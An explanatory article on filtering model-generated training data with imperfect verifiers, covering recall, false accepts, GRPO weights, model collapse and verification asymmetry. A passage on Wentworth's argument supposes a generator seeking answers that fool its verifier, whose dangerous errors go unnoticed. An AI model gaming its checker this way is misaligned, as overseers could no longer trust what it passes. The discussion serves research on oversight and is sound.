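# Filtering model-generated training data with a verifier that misses many correct answers

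## How models are trained on their own checked answers

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time by estimating which token is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. For mathematics and programming, the examples are worked solutions, and hiring people to write good ones is slow and expensive. Many developers therefore let a model write the solutions and train only on those that pass an automatic check.

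The generator is the model that writes candidate answers, and the verifier is whatever accepts or rejects them. The verifier can be a few lines of code that compare an answer with a key, a set of software tests, or another language model. Rejection sampling means drawing many candidates per problem and keeping only those the verifier accepts. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) call fine-tuning on the accepted answers a standard method for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps.

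Verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones, sometimes only because the model wrote "0.5" and the answer key has "1/2". A rejected correct answer never reaches the training set, so inspecting the finished data won't reveal that it is missing.

### One pass of the pipeline

A simple math problem might ask how much more sugar a cook needs if a recipe calls for 3/4 of a cup and the cook has 1/4 of a cup. The answer key lists "1/2". A simple programming problem might ask for a function that returns the largest number in a list. Instead of an answer key, it has two tests, which require the function to return 3 for the list 3, 1, 2 and 5 for a list containing only 5. Real problem sets are much the same, but larger. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) used 7,500 competition problems with known answers from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming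 problems with test cases from the APPS dataset.

The generator attempts each problem several times, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Singh and colleagues sampled 32 attempts per problem for mathematics and 64 for code. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) sampled four for its vision-language model, which is built for agents in the physical world.

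Suppose four attempts at the sugar problem end in "1/2", "0.5", "1" and "1/4". The verifier extracts each final answer and compares it with the key. If it compares character by character, it accepts "1/2" and rejects the other three, even though "0.5" is also correct. For the programming problem, the verifier runs each candidate on the tests. One candidate initially sets the largest number to 0 and replaces it whenever the list contains a larger one. It passes both tests but is wrong, because it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. Another candidate finds the largest number correctly but fails because its function has a different name from the one the tests call.

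Both verifiers check results and ignore the reasoning behind them. An attempt that doubles the cook's 1/4 for no reason also arrives at 1/2 and passes. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) assumed in *STaR* that reasoning that ends in a right answer is better, on the whole, than reasoning that ends in a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that passing a lucky attempt is a verifier error if the developer's aim is valid reasoning, but that most work takes a correct final answer as the standard.

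Developers then usually discard some of the answers the verifier has accepted. With the smallest model that Yuan and colleagues tested, an average of 53 of the 100 attempts per question were correct, but only about five of those used different calculations, and the researchers dropped the repeats. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten solutions per problem because easy problems would otherwise have filled the dataset. A strict verifier that rejects half of the correct answers may therefore do almost no harm when those answers are plentiful and repetitive, but on a hard problem with a single correct attempt, one mistaken rejection leaves no correct solution to train on.

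Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that training changes) to make the kept solutions more probable. It raises the sum of log π(y | x) over all kept pairs of a problem x and a solution y, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y when given x. The fine-tuned model can then generate solutions for another round. Zelikman and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both restarted fine-tuning from the original model in every round to limit overfitting, in which a model fits its training problems closely and gets worse at others. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, further rounds raised mathematics scores, but in programming most of the gain came in the first round and later rounds undid part of it.

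A problem with no accepted answer adds nothing to the training data, so the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, as Zelikman and colleagues observed. Coverage is the share of training problems with at least one accepted correct answer. Rejecting the only correct answer the model generated for a problem lowers coverage just as a failure to solve the problem would.

### The four outcomes

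Every candidate is either correct or wrong, and the verifier either accepts or rejects it. Here are invented counts for 1,000 candidates.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Wrong | 6 | 594 | 600 |
| Total | 126 | 874 | 1,000 |

Five quantities follow from the table:

- The solve rate (a) is the share of candidates that are correct before filtering: 400 of 1,000, or 40%.
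- Recall (R) is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts: 120 of 400, or 30%.
- The false-accept rate (F) is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts: 6 of 600, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct: 120 of 126, or about 95%.
- Yield is the share of all candidates that the verifier accepts: 126 of 1,000, or 12.6%.

A false reject is a correct candidate that the verifier rejects, and the table has 280 of them. Much of the literature, including Gupta and Joshi, uses the statistical terms "false negative" for a false reject and "false positive" for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

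This verifier rejects seven of every ten correct answers, but about 95% of the answers it accepts are correct. Its rejections are much less informative than its acceptances, since nearly a third of the answers it rejects are correct. A more lenient verifier might accept 380 of the 400 correct candidates and 120 of the 600 wrong ones. Its recall is 95%, but its precision is only 76%, so almost a quarter of the training set is wrong. It supplies more than three times as many correct answers as the first verifier and twenty times as many wrong ones. A developer can't determine from these counts alone which dataset trains the better model.

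Precision and yield also depend on the generator, because they change with its solve rate even when R and F stay fixed. Yield is the only one of the five quantities that a developer can measure from a filtering run alone, since the others require knowing which answers are correct. For example, in *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about the weather, 31.7% of attempts by a model with 4 billion parameters earned full credit from the verifier and had used the required tool, compared with 55.0% for a model with 27 billion. The paper attributes the difference to the larger model solving the tasks more reliably. That is probably right, although a higher yield could also come from answers in a format that the verifier handles better.

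### Filter and reward

So far the verifier has acted as a filter, keeping rejected answers out of the training set. It can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which each output receives a score and the model's parameters shift towards outputs that score well. Rejected answers then still affect the model, because training makes it less likely to produce them.

The four answers to the sugar problem show the difference. A widely used reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores a group of answers to the same problem and then compares each score with the rest of the group. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its weight in training is

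Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

With a reward of 1 for "1/2" and 0 for "0.5", "1" and "1/4", the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. GRPO therefore gives the accepted answer a weight of about +1.73 and each rejected answer about −0.58. The correct answer "0.5" gets the same negative weight as the wrong answer "1", so training makes both less likely. Under a filter, the weights are 1, 0, 0 and 0. A false reject removes one good example from the filter's training data, whereas in reinforcement learning it also trains the model against a correct answer. If the verifier rejects all four answers, every GRPO weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, just as with a filter.

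Training on the accepted answers also makes the dropped ones a little less likely, because probabilities add up to one. Making "1/2" more likely makes everything else less likely, including "0.5". Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked this out token by token and found that training on correct answers alone narrows the range of solutions a model produces. How much it helps to train on the rejected answers as well is still disputed. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found training on accepted answers alone nearly as good as GRPO in mathematics, but it was unstable in the experiments in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), most of all in a very small model. According to *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), some researchers argue that under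 the usual assumptions GRPO amounts to repeated, filtered fine-tuning that also uses the rejected answers.

### Model collapse

Training on unfiltered model output has a poor reputation, largely because of model collapse, the loss of quality or variety when models train repeatedly on such output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) explain it mainly through sampling. If a model writes 1,000 texts, a kind of text with a probability below one in 1,000 will appear less than once on average. The next model, trained on those 1,000 texts, may never see an example and so may never produce one. Rare material disappears first, and after enough generations the output barely resembles the original data. When the researchers fine-tuned a small language model over successive generations on text from its predecessors, its performance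 fell. It fell only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round. The danger comes from what they call "indiscriminate" use of model output. Critics also object that many of the more catastrophic forecasts rest on unrealistic training setups, according to a literature survey in *Context Collapse* (2026).

A verifier can pick out good answers that a model produces but often fails to identify itself. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a model to compute eigenvalues, a standard quantity in linear algebra. Its single best guess was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of test problems, but at least one of 50 candidates was that accurate for 60.4%. An imperfect verifier can be enough, but its faults affect the trained model. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, retrained an image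 model 40 times on its own pictures of handwritten digits. With a verifier the digits became clearer, and without one they degraded badly. Their theory, worked out for a simple statistical model, predicts that the gains level off and may reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable, because repeated filtering pulls the model towards the verifier's bias. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows that selection can also reduce variety by itself when organisations select using only their own scarce data.

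### From STaR to verifiable rewards

Filtering is older than most of this work on collapse. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues used the loop to train a model with 6 billion parameters, which then scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, about the same as a model thirty times its size trained to answer directly. They took one attempt per problem and, when it failed, showed the model the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. In August 2023 Yuan and colleagues instead sampled many random attempts per problem and named the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school word problems from 35.9% to 41.7%, and to 49.3% with solutions pooled from several models. That December Singh and colleagues repeated the cycle over several rounds with larger models, a method they called ReST-EM, and found that the models learned more from their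 own checked solutions than from human ones. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, named the version that uses rewards "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The Chinese company DeepSeek then made it famous with its R1 models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, report that rewarding correct final answers raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

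Developers still use filters alongside reinforcement learning. The full R1 pipeline used both rejection sampling and reinforcement learning, and *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* describes a filtering stage, which kept about a million examples, between two stages of reinforcement learning. Developers often take the verifier's reliability for granted. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) justifies using verifiable rewards on the grounds that every training prompt admits "an unambiguous, programmatic correctness check". But a programmatic check can still be wrong, as when it fails to match "0.5" with "1/2".

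A developer whose strict verifier rejects many correct answers can make up for the loss by sampling more candidates. At the rates in the table, the verifier would accept about 20 wrong answers and 400 correct ones from about 3,300 candidates. A perfect verifier would have kept the same number of correct answers from the first 1,000. Whether the larger sample is a fair substitute depends on which answers the strict verifier rejects. If it rejects every answer written as a decimal, sampling more candidates will not add any to the training set.

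## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

Training a model on its own checked answers helps only if the verifier can judge answers that the generator can't reliably produce. Developers usually assume it can, because they expect checking a solution to be easier than finding one. Checking is easier for many tasks, but the reason varies from task to task and affects which mistakes a verifier makes.

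### Three sources of an easy check

Some problems are easy to check because of their mathematical structure. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 can take dozens of attempts, but confirming that 83 and 97 are right takes one multiplication. The gap grows with larger numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. The factors of the result can be confirmed in a split second but are practically impossible to find. Checking a completed sudoku only requires looking at each row, column and box.

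Some answers in linear algebra are also easier to check than to produce. An eigenvector of a matrix (a table of numbers) is a nonzero vector that the matrix only rescales. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), so one multiplication shows that (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. The eigenvalue problems in Feng and colleagues' experiment are similar, although checking an eigenvalue without its eigenvector takes more work.

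Some solvers also produce a certificate, which is extra evidence that makes the answer quick to check. Cook mentions certificates that a large number is prime and certificates that no better solution to an optimisation problem exists, which could let a phone verify what a powerful computer found. Showing that a problem has no solution is usually harder than showing that it has one, because a failed search may just have been too short.

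Other checks are easy because the verifier has information that the generator lacks. Without an answer key, a competition problem may be as hard to check as to solve. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, calls the key privileged information and distinguishes this case from tasks that come with their own tests. The advantage comes from the dataset rather than the task. Even with the key, the verifier can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2".

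A verifier can also run code, which lets it see what a program does with a given input without understanding the program. To judge whether the result is correct, it usually needs the expected output too, so most software tests combine running the code with privileged information. Sorting is an exception, because a verifier can confirm that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input without knowing the answer. But running a program shows only how it behaves on the inputs tried, which is why the faulty largest-number function passed its tests.

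Verifiers that rely on structure can be almost free of both false positives and false negatives. Those that rely on an answer key tend to reject correct answers in unfamiliar forms, and those that run code tend to accept programs with bugs that their tests miss.

### Wei's verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei describes how some tasks are much easier to check than to do and why this matters for training. His examples include sudoku, crosswords, and the code behind a site like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write although any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. The Instagram example overstates how easy checking is, since a layperson can see that the pages load but not that the passwords are safe.

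Wei also gives examples of tasks that are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy for the general population would take years. Other tasks take about as much effort to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers or writing a data-processing program, which a checker has to follow through someone else's code.

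A task can become easier to check if someone does some of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Wei points out that this doesn't always make checking trivial. A list of famous players would help check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer might not be on it. A verifier that accepted only names on the list would accept no wrong answers if the list was accurate, but it would reject every obscure player. Its recall would depend on how often the generator named famous players.

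Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The verdict follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible, which Wei calls low noise.
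- The check can rank solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's main evidence is that AI systems have solved most proposed benchmarks (standard tests). He notes that benchmarks failing the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because it leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. His other example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. One of the problems it worked on, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1, meets all five conditions.

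The low-noise condition is too coarse for a filter because it combines false rejects and false accepts. The correlation between verdict and correctness is about 0.43 for the strict verifier, which has 95% precision, and 0.73 for the lenient one, which has 76%. By Wei's standard the lenient verifier is clearly better, even though it lets through far more mistakes. Wei was writing about reinforcement learning, where false rejects do more harm and the correlation may be a reasonable guide. A developer who only wants to know how clean the surviving data will be should look at precision instead.

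### Two cheap checks for arithmetic

Checking a sum by adding the numbers again takes as much work as the original addition, as Wei's 900-digit example shows. Checking is still easy in practice because the verifier can be a calculator program, which is exact and uses almost no compute, while a language model writes the sum one token at a time and can get any digit wrong. Arithmetic also suits experiments on verifiers because every sum has exactly one correct value, so researchers can measure any other verifier's recall and false-accept rate against the calculator.

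A much older check, casting out nines, doesn't redo the calculation. It replaces each number by the sum of its digits, then adds the digits of the result, and so on until one digit remains (counting 9 as 0). That digit is the remainder after division by 9. To check 4,728 + 3,596 = 8,324:

- 4,728 gives 4 + 7 + 2 + 8 = 21, and then 3.
- 3,596 gives 3 + 5 + 9 + 6 = 23, and then 5.
- 8,324 gives 8 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 17, and then 8.

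Since 3 + 5 = 8, the sum passes. A correct sum always passes, so recall is 1. If someone forgets a carry and writes 8,314, the last line gives 7 and the check rejects the answer. But 8,234 also passes, because swapping two digits doesn't change their total.

If wrong answers were spread evenly over the possible remainders, about one in nine would pass, but real mistakes may not be spread evenly. Suppose a model produces 400 correct sums and 600 wrong ones. With evenly spread errors, about 67 wrong answers pass and precision is 86%. If every error is a single forgotten carry, none pass and precision is 100%. If every error is a swap of two digits, all 600 pass and precision is 40%, the same as without the filter. The false-accept rate depends on the kinds of mistakes the generator makes as well as on the verifier. A verifier error that depends on a property of the answer in this way is a patterned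 error. Repeating the check doesn't help, because the same wrong answer passes every time.

Casting out elevens, which alternately adds and subtracts the digits, might help because it catches any swap of neighbouring digits. But like casting out nines, it misses a swap of digits two places apart, such as 2,384 for 8,324.

Casting out nines saves little work on addition, since it has to read every digit, but it saves far more on multiplication. Multiplying two 900-digit numbers by the school method takes 810,000 single-digit multiplications, while the check reads about 3,600 digits.

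Freivalds' algorithm is a check on matrix multiplication that avoids the problem of patterned errors. Lecture notes for the University of Washington's *CSE525* date it to 1977 and describe it as one of the first published uses of randomness in algorithms. Given square matrices A, B and C with n rows each, it tests whether AB = C in three steps:

1. Choose a vector r at random, with each entry equal to 0 or 1.
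2. Compute Br, multiply the result by A, and separately compute Cr.
3. Accept if the two results are equal, and reject otherwise.

The check is fast because its order of multiplication avoids computing AB. For n = 1,000, the school method of multiplying matrices needs a billion multiplications, while one round of the check needs about three million. The check's running time grows with n², and even the best known method for computing the product grows faster than that, according to lecture notes from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign (UIUC, 2019).

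For a small example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). Suppose a generator gets the last entry wrong and writes 13. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Reject |
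| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Reject |

The wrong matrix passes for half of the choices of r, and no wrong matrix passes for more than half. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. If the other entries of r stay fixed, changing entry j from 0 to 1 changes entry i of Dr by d, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. So at least half of all choices of r expose the mistake.

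If C is correct, the two results are equal for every r, so recall is 1. Repeating the check k times with fresh vectors, and accepting only if every round passes, keeps recall at 1 and lowers the false-accept rate to at most 2⁻ᵏ. Twenty rounds lower the rate to less than one in a million and use about 6% of the multiplications the school method needs. The guarantee holds for every wrong matrix, whatever mistakes the generator tends to make, because the verifier picks the vectors at random.

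All of this assumes exact arithmetic. Computers often round decimals, so A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even when C is as accurate as the machine allows. A verifier that requires exact equality would then reject good answers, but allowing small differences might let it accept small mistakes. This matters in practice because such checks are sometimes used on very large matrices. Mascagni, Ji and Li developed a version for computers prone to occasional hardware errors, using normally distributed random numbers in place of 0s and 1s.

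### Where producing is easier than checking

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that checking an answer isn't easier than producing it in general. He thinks the contrary intuition often comes from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most theorists believe that some NP problems can't be solved quickly, which would make solving them harder than checking their solutions. But NP includes only problems with quick checks, so it doesn't show that checking is easier than producing when checking is slow.

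His counterexample is the halting problem. Suppose the task is to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is trivial, since a single line that prints a word will do. But checking answers is impossible in general, because no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Several commenters objected that this comparison is uneven, because the generator chooses one easy program while the verifier must handle every program anyone might write. One compared the task to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a twelve-inch pile is easy, and measuring one that might be 6.0000001 inches tall is hard, but the person checking can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and ask for another.

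A verifier may have to reject some correct answers to avoid accepting wrong ones. For example, a verifier could check whether programs halt by running each one for ten seconds and accepting it only if it has stopped. It never accepts a program that runs forever, so F = 0. It also rejects programs that take longer than ten seconds to stop, so R is below 1 whenever the generator writes such programs. A longer limit raises recall, but no fixed limit is long enough for every program that halts. The halting theorem rules out a verifier that always reaches a verdict and has both R = 1 and F = 0 on all programs, but it allows F = 0 with lower recall.

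Another commenter suggested a stricter rule, accepting only programs with no loops and no functions that call themselves. If 900 of 1,000 candidates halt and 90 of those satisfy the rule, recall is 10% and precision is 100%. That is good enough for someone who needs one halting program. The drawback of using the rule to filter training data is that the accepted programs would contain no loops for a model to learn from. Asking for another try also works only if the generator can produce a correct answer that the verifier accepts.

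Wentworth replied that if the generator is looking for answers that will fool the verifier, the dangerous false accepts won't look doubtful, so nobody will send them back. He added that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to find every mistake, and that writing secure software is easier than confirming that someone else's software is secure. The commenter who had proposed sending back doubtful programs thought that a reasonable chance of catching a fault was enough for delegating work to AI, and that anyone who finds a security hole can prove it by breaking in. Breaking in is a good way to prove a known fault but, as a third participant pointed out, it is less helpful for establishing that no faults remain.

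Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), where he attributed the view that verification is easier than generation to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He argued that most goods in his house have faults he didn't notice when he bought them, even though fixing them would have been worth the cost. A commenter considered outputs risky only when a reviewer confidently approves them despite having missed something, not when the reviewer is left unsure. Rejecting every doubtful output lowers recall but doesn't catch the faults a reviewer has missed.

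How much this matters depends on how much harm a false accept does. Wentworth was concerned with handing alignment research to AI systems, where one missed error might be very serious. A few wrong solutions in a mathematics dataset probably do little harm. The generator in rejection sampling also isn't initially trained to get mistakes past the verifier, although training on accepted mistakes can make them more common.

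### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Language models are sometimes better at judging an answer than at producing it, even when they have no answer key, no code to run and no useful mathematical structure. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls this difference in ability a generation-verification gap and distinguishes three kinds. A computational gap occurs when a problem is harder to solve than to check. An aesthetic gap occurs when someone can recognise good writing or art but can't make it. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it, as when someone can pick a name from a list but can't remember it unprompted.

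Measuring a filter's recall and false-accept rate requires agreement about which answers are correct. Facts and computations usually allow such agreement, but aesthetic judgements don't. Facts are also useful for research because experimenters can control how often a model sees each one.

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten differently worded sentences stating each one. They fine-tuned eight open models on the sentences and regularly tested whether the models could state each fact, accept it as correct and reject a false version. The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. With more training the gap usually closed, although it persisted throughout in one of the smallest models. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce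 the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

Researchers concluded that a model passes through three stages as it sees more data about a fact. With very little data, it can neither produce nor verify the fact. With somewhat more, it can verify the fact but not reliably produce it, and with plenty, it can do both. A filter is mainly useful in the second stage, because in the first its verdicts are close to guesses and in the third the generator rarely needs correcting.

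Larger commercial models showed the same progression on real facts. Davidson and colleagues tested them on S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models reached the third regime earliest for the share prices, which people write about most, and never fully reached it for the lottery numbers, which people write about least. On basketball scores from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores (its recall) and 12% of false ones (its false-accept rate). If those rates held for its own answers, filtering would raise the share that were correct from 50% to about 87%. They might not hold, because the researchers supplied the false scores, and a model may be more likely to accept its own mistakes.

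Facts that change cause a different problem. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on sentences that replaced an old answer with a new one, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. The training data had never stated that the old answer was wrong. Commercial models showed a similar weakness with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. When asked whether a song had held a certain position in a given week, the models rejected the song that held it a week earlier or later less often than they rejected a random song from the top ten. A filter that used such a model as its verifier would tend to let outdated answers through.

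## How recall and false accepts determine what survives

After filtering, about 87% of GPT 5.4's basketball scores would be correct. This estimate depends only on the solve rate a (0.50), the recall R (0.80) and the false-accept rate F (0.12). These three numbers also determine how many candidates a developer has to generate.

### Yield, precision and odds

A share a of the candidates is correct and the verifier accepts a share R of those, so correct survivors make up aR of all candidates. The remaining 1 − a are wrong, and the verifier accepts a share F of them. Adding the two gives

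yield = aR + (1 − a)F.

Precision is the correct part of the yield:

precision = aR / (aR + (1 − a)F).

For the basketball scores, half of the candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts 80% of the correct ones and 12% of the wrong ones. Correct survivors are therefore 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 of all candidates, and wrong survivors are 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06. The share of survivors that are correct is 0.40 / 0.46, or about 87%.

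The effect of a filter is easier to see in odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one. Before filtering the odds are a/(1 − a). Dividing the correct survivors by the wrong survivors gives

odds after filtering = a/(1 − a) × R/F.

The filter multiplies the odds that a sample is correct by R/F, so recall and false accepts affect precision only through their ratio. A verifier with R = 0.40 and F = 0.01 multiplies the odds by 40, and so does one with R = 0.80 and F = 0.02. The second has twice the yield but the same precision. If R equals F, the filter leaves the odds unchanged, and if R is smaller than F, it lowers them.

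When the false-accept rate F is small, even small changes in it strongly affect the odds that an accepted answer is correct. Raising F from 0.01 to 0.02 halves those odds, the same effect as cutting recall from 0.40 to 0.20.

### Two verifiers compared

Suppose a developer can choose between a strict verifier A and a lenient verifier B.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (R) | 0.40 | 0.95 |
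| False-accept rate (F) | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| R/F | 40 | 9.5 |
| Precision at a = 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Candidates for 10,000 survivors at a = 0.20 | 114,000 | 37,000 |
| Precision at a = 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Candidates for 10,000 survivors at a = 0.02 | 562,000 | 85,000 |

At a solve rate of 0.20, the model generates one correct answer for every four wrong ones. Verifier A multiplies those odds by 40, which leaves ten correct survivors for each wrong one, a precision of 10/11. Verifier B multiplies them by 9.5, which leaves about 2.4 correct survivors for each wrong one. Out of 10,000 survivors, about 900 are wrong with A and about 3,000 with B. However, A needs about three times as many candidates to produce the same number of survivors, because it accepts 8.8% of them and B accepts 27%.

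At a solve rate of 0.02 there are 49 wrong answers for every correct one, so more than half of A's survivors are wrong, even though A is 40 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. With a recall of 0.40 and a false-accept rate of 1%, A keeps an average of 0.49 wrong answers for every 0.40 correct ones. To reach 90% precision on problems this hard, a verifier with the same recall would need a false-accept rate below about 0.0009, or one wrong answer in 1,100.

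The table holds R and F fixed while the solve rate changes, but real generators may not behave that way. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined programs that 17 models wrote for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using the original tests as the verifier and a larger set of tests as the truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o, which confirmed a pattern first reported in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). Even with perfect recall, R/F would fall from about 67 for Vicuna-7B to about 3 for GPT-4o. A better generator produces fewer wrong answers, but a larger share of them pass the tests, so a developer who switches to one has to measure F again.

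### Making up for recall with more samples

A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability aR. The chance that a problem ends up with at least one correct survivor after N samples is therefore

1 − (1 − aR)ᴺ.

If a problem has a solve rate of 0.02 and the verifier has perfect recall, 100 samples give an 87% chance that at least one correct answer survives the filter. With a recall of 0.40, reaching the same chance requires 250 samples. The expected number of correct survivors is two in both cases. As long as correct answers are rare, dividing recall by 2.5 requires about 2.5 times as many samples for the same chance of a correct survivor.

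This calculation ignores the wrong answers that survive alongside the correct ones. Iyengar derived the chance that one survivor, picked at random, is correct:

precision × [1 − (1 − yield)ᴺ].

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. He derived the formula for systems that must submit a single answer to a user, but it applies equally to a developer who keeps one random survivor per problem. At a solve rate of 0.02, the two verifiers give these chances of keeping a correct answer:

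| Samples per problem | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 11.6% |
| 100 | 37.5% | 16.2% |
| No limit | 44.9% | 16.2% |

With few samples, the lenient verifier, B, does better because A usually accepts nothing. A overtakes B at 24 samples. B hardly improves after that, because it has almost certainly accepted an answer already, and that answer is probably wrong. Neither verifier can do better than its precision, however many samples are drawn.

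Drawing more samples doesn't help on problems where recall is zero, because if aR = 0, the chance of a correct survivor is zero for every N. An average recall can hide these problems. Suppose verifier A's recall is 0.40 on every problem, and every problem has a solve rate of 0.02. Then 250 samples give about 87% of problems a correct survivor. If recall is instead 1 on 40% of the problems and 0 on the rest, perhaps because the answer key has a format the model never uses, the average is still 0.40, but at most 40% of problems can have a correct survivor, however many samples the developer draws.

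The excluded problems may still contribute data. With F = 0.01, there is a 91% chance that at least one wrong answer to such a problem survives 250 samples. All the training examples for that problem are then wrong, and further sampling only adds more wrong examples.

### Why easy problems dominate

Even a perfect verifier, with R = 1 and F = 0, changes the mix of problems in the training data. If the generator attempts two problems 100 times each and solves one 90% of the time and the other 2% of the time, 90 solutions to the first and two to the second survive, so the easier problem makes up 98% of the data. When every problem gets the same number of attempts, a problem's share of the correct survivors is proportional to its solve rate multiplied by the verifier's recall on it.

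A cap on solutions per problem, like the limit of ten that Singh and colleagues used, narrows the ratio in this example from 45:1 to 5:1. It doesn't help with problems that have no correct attempts, which can be common. On 128 problems from MATH, an average of 27% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts were correct. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. Iyengar reports that the actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Adding a second model helped little, since different models tended to fail on the same problems.

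An imperfect verifier adds wrong answers, and these gather on the hard problems. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* uses a simple model with easy and hard tasks and one verifier for both, which makes the effect easy to calculate. Let half of 10,000 candidates come from problems with a solve rate of 0.38 and half from problems with a solve rate of 0.02, so that the average is 0.20 again. Verifier A then keeps:

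| | Correct survivors | Wrong survivors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problems | 760 | 31 | 96% |
| Harder problems | 40 | 49 | 45% |
| All | 800 | 80 | 91% |

The overall precision is still 91%, but the harder problems supply 5% of the correct survivors and 61% of the wrong ones. A developer who checks a random sample of the dataset will mostly see easy problems with good solutions, and could miss that more than half of the surviving solutions to hard problems are wrong.

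### The argument for modest recall

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made an early version of the case for tolerating low recall. He had proposed building an "alignment MVP" (minimal viable product), an AI system just good enough to speed up research on making more capable systems safe. *Can we safely automate alignment research* adopts his term. In the discussion that followed his proposal, Leike argued that rejecting the system's good research ideas is a much smaller problem than accepting its bad ones, because extra computing power can produce more good ideas.

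Applied to training data, the argument needs four premises:

- Samples are cheap, so the developer can afford about 1/R times as many.
- False rejects are unrelated to anything the model has to learn.
- The false-accept rate is very low.
- Every class of problem has some chance of producing an accepted correct answer.

If all four hold, the correct survivors are a random selection of the correct candidates, and drawing more candidates makes up for the correct ones the verifier rejected. The resulting dataset is nearly the same as the one a perfect verifier would have produced from fewer samples.

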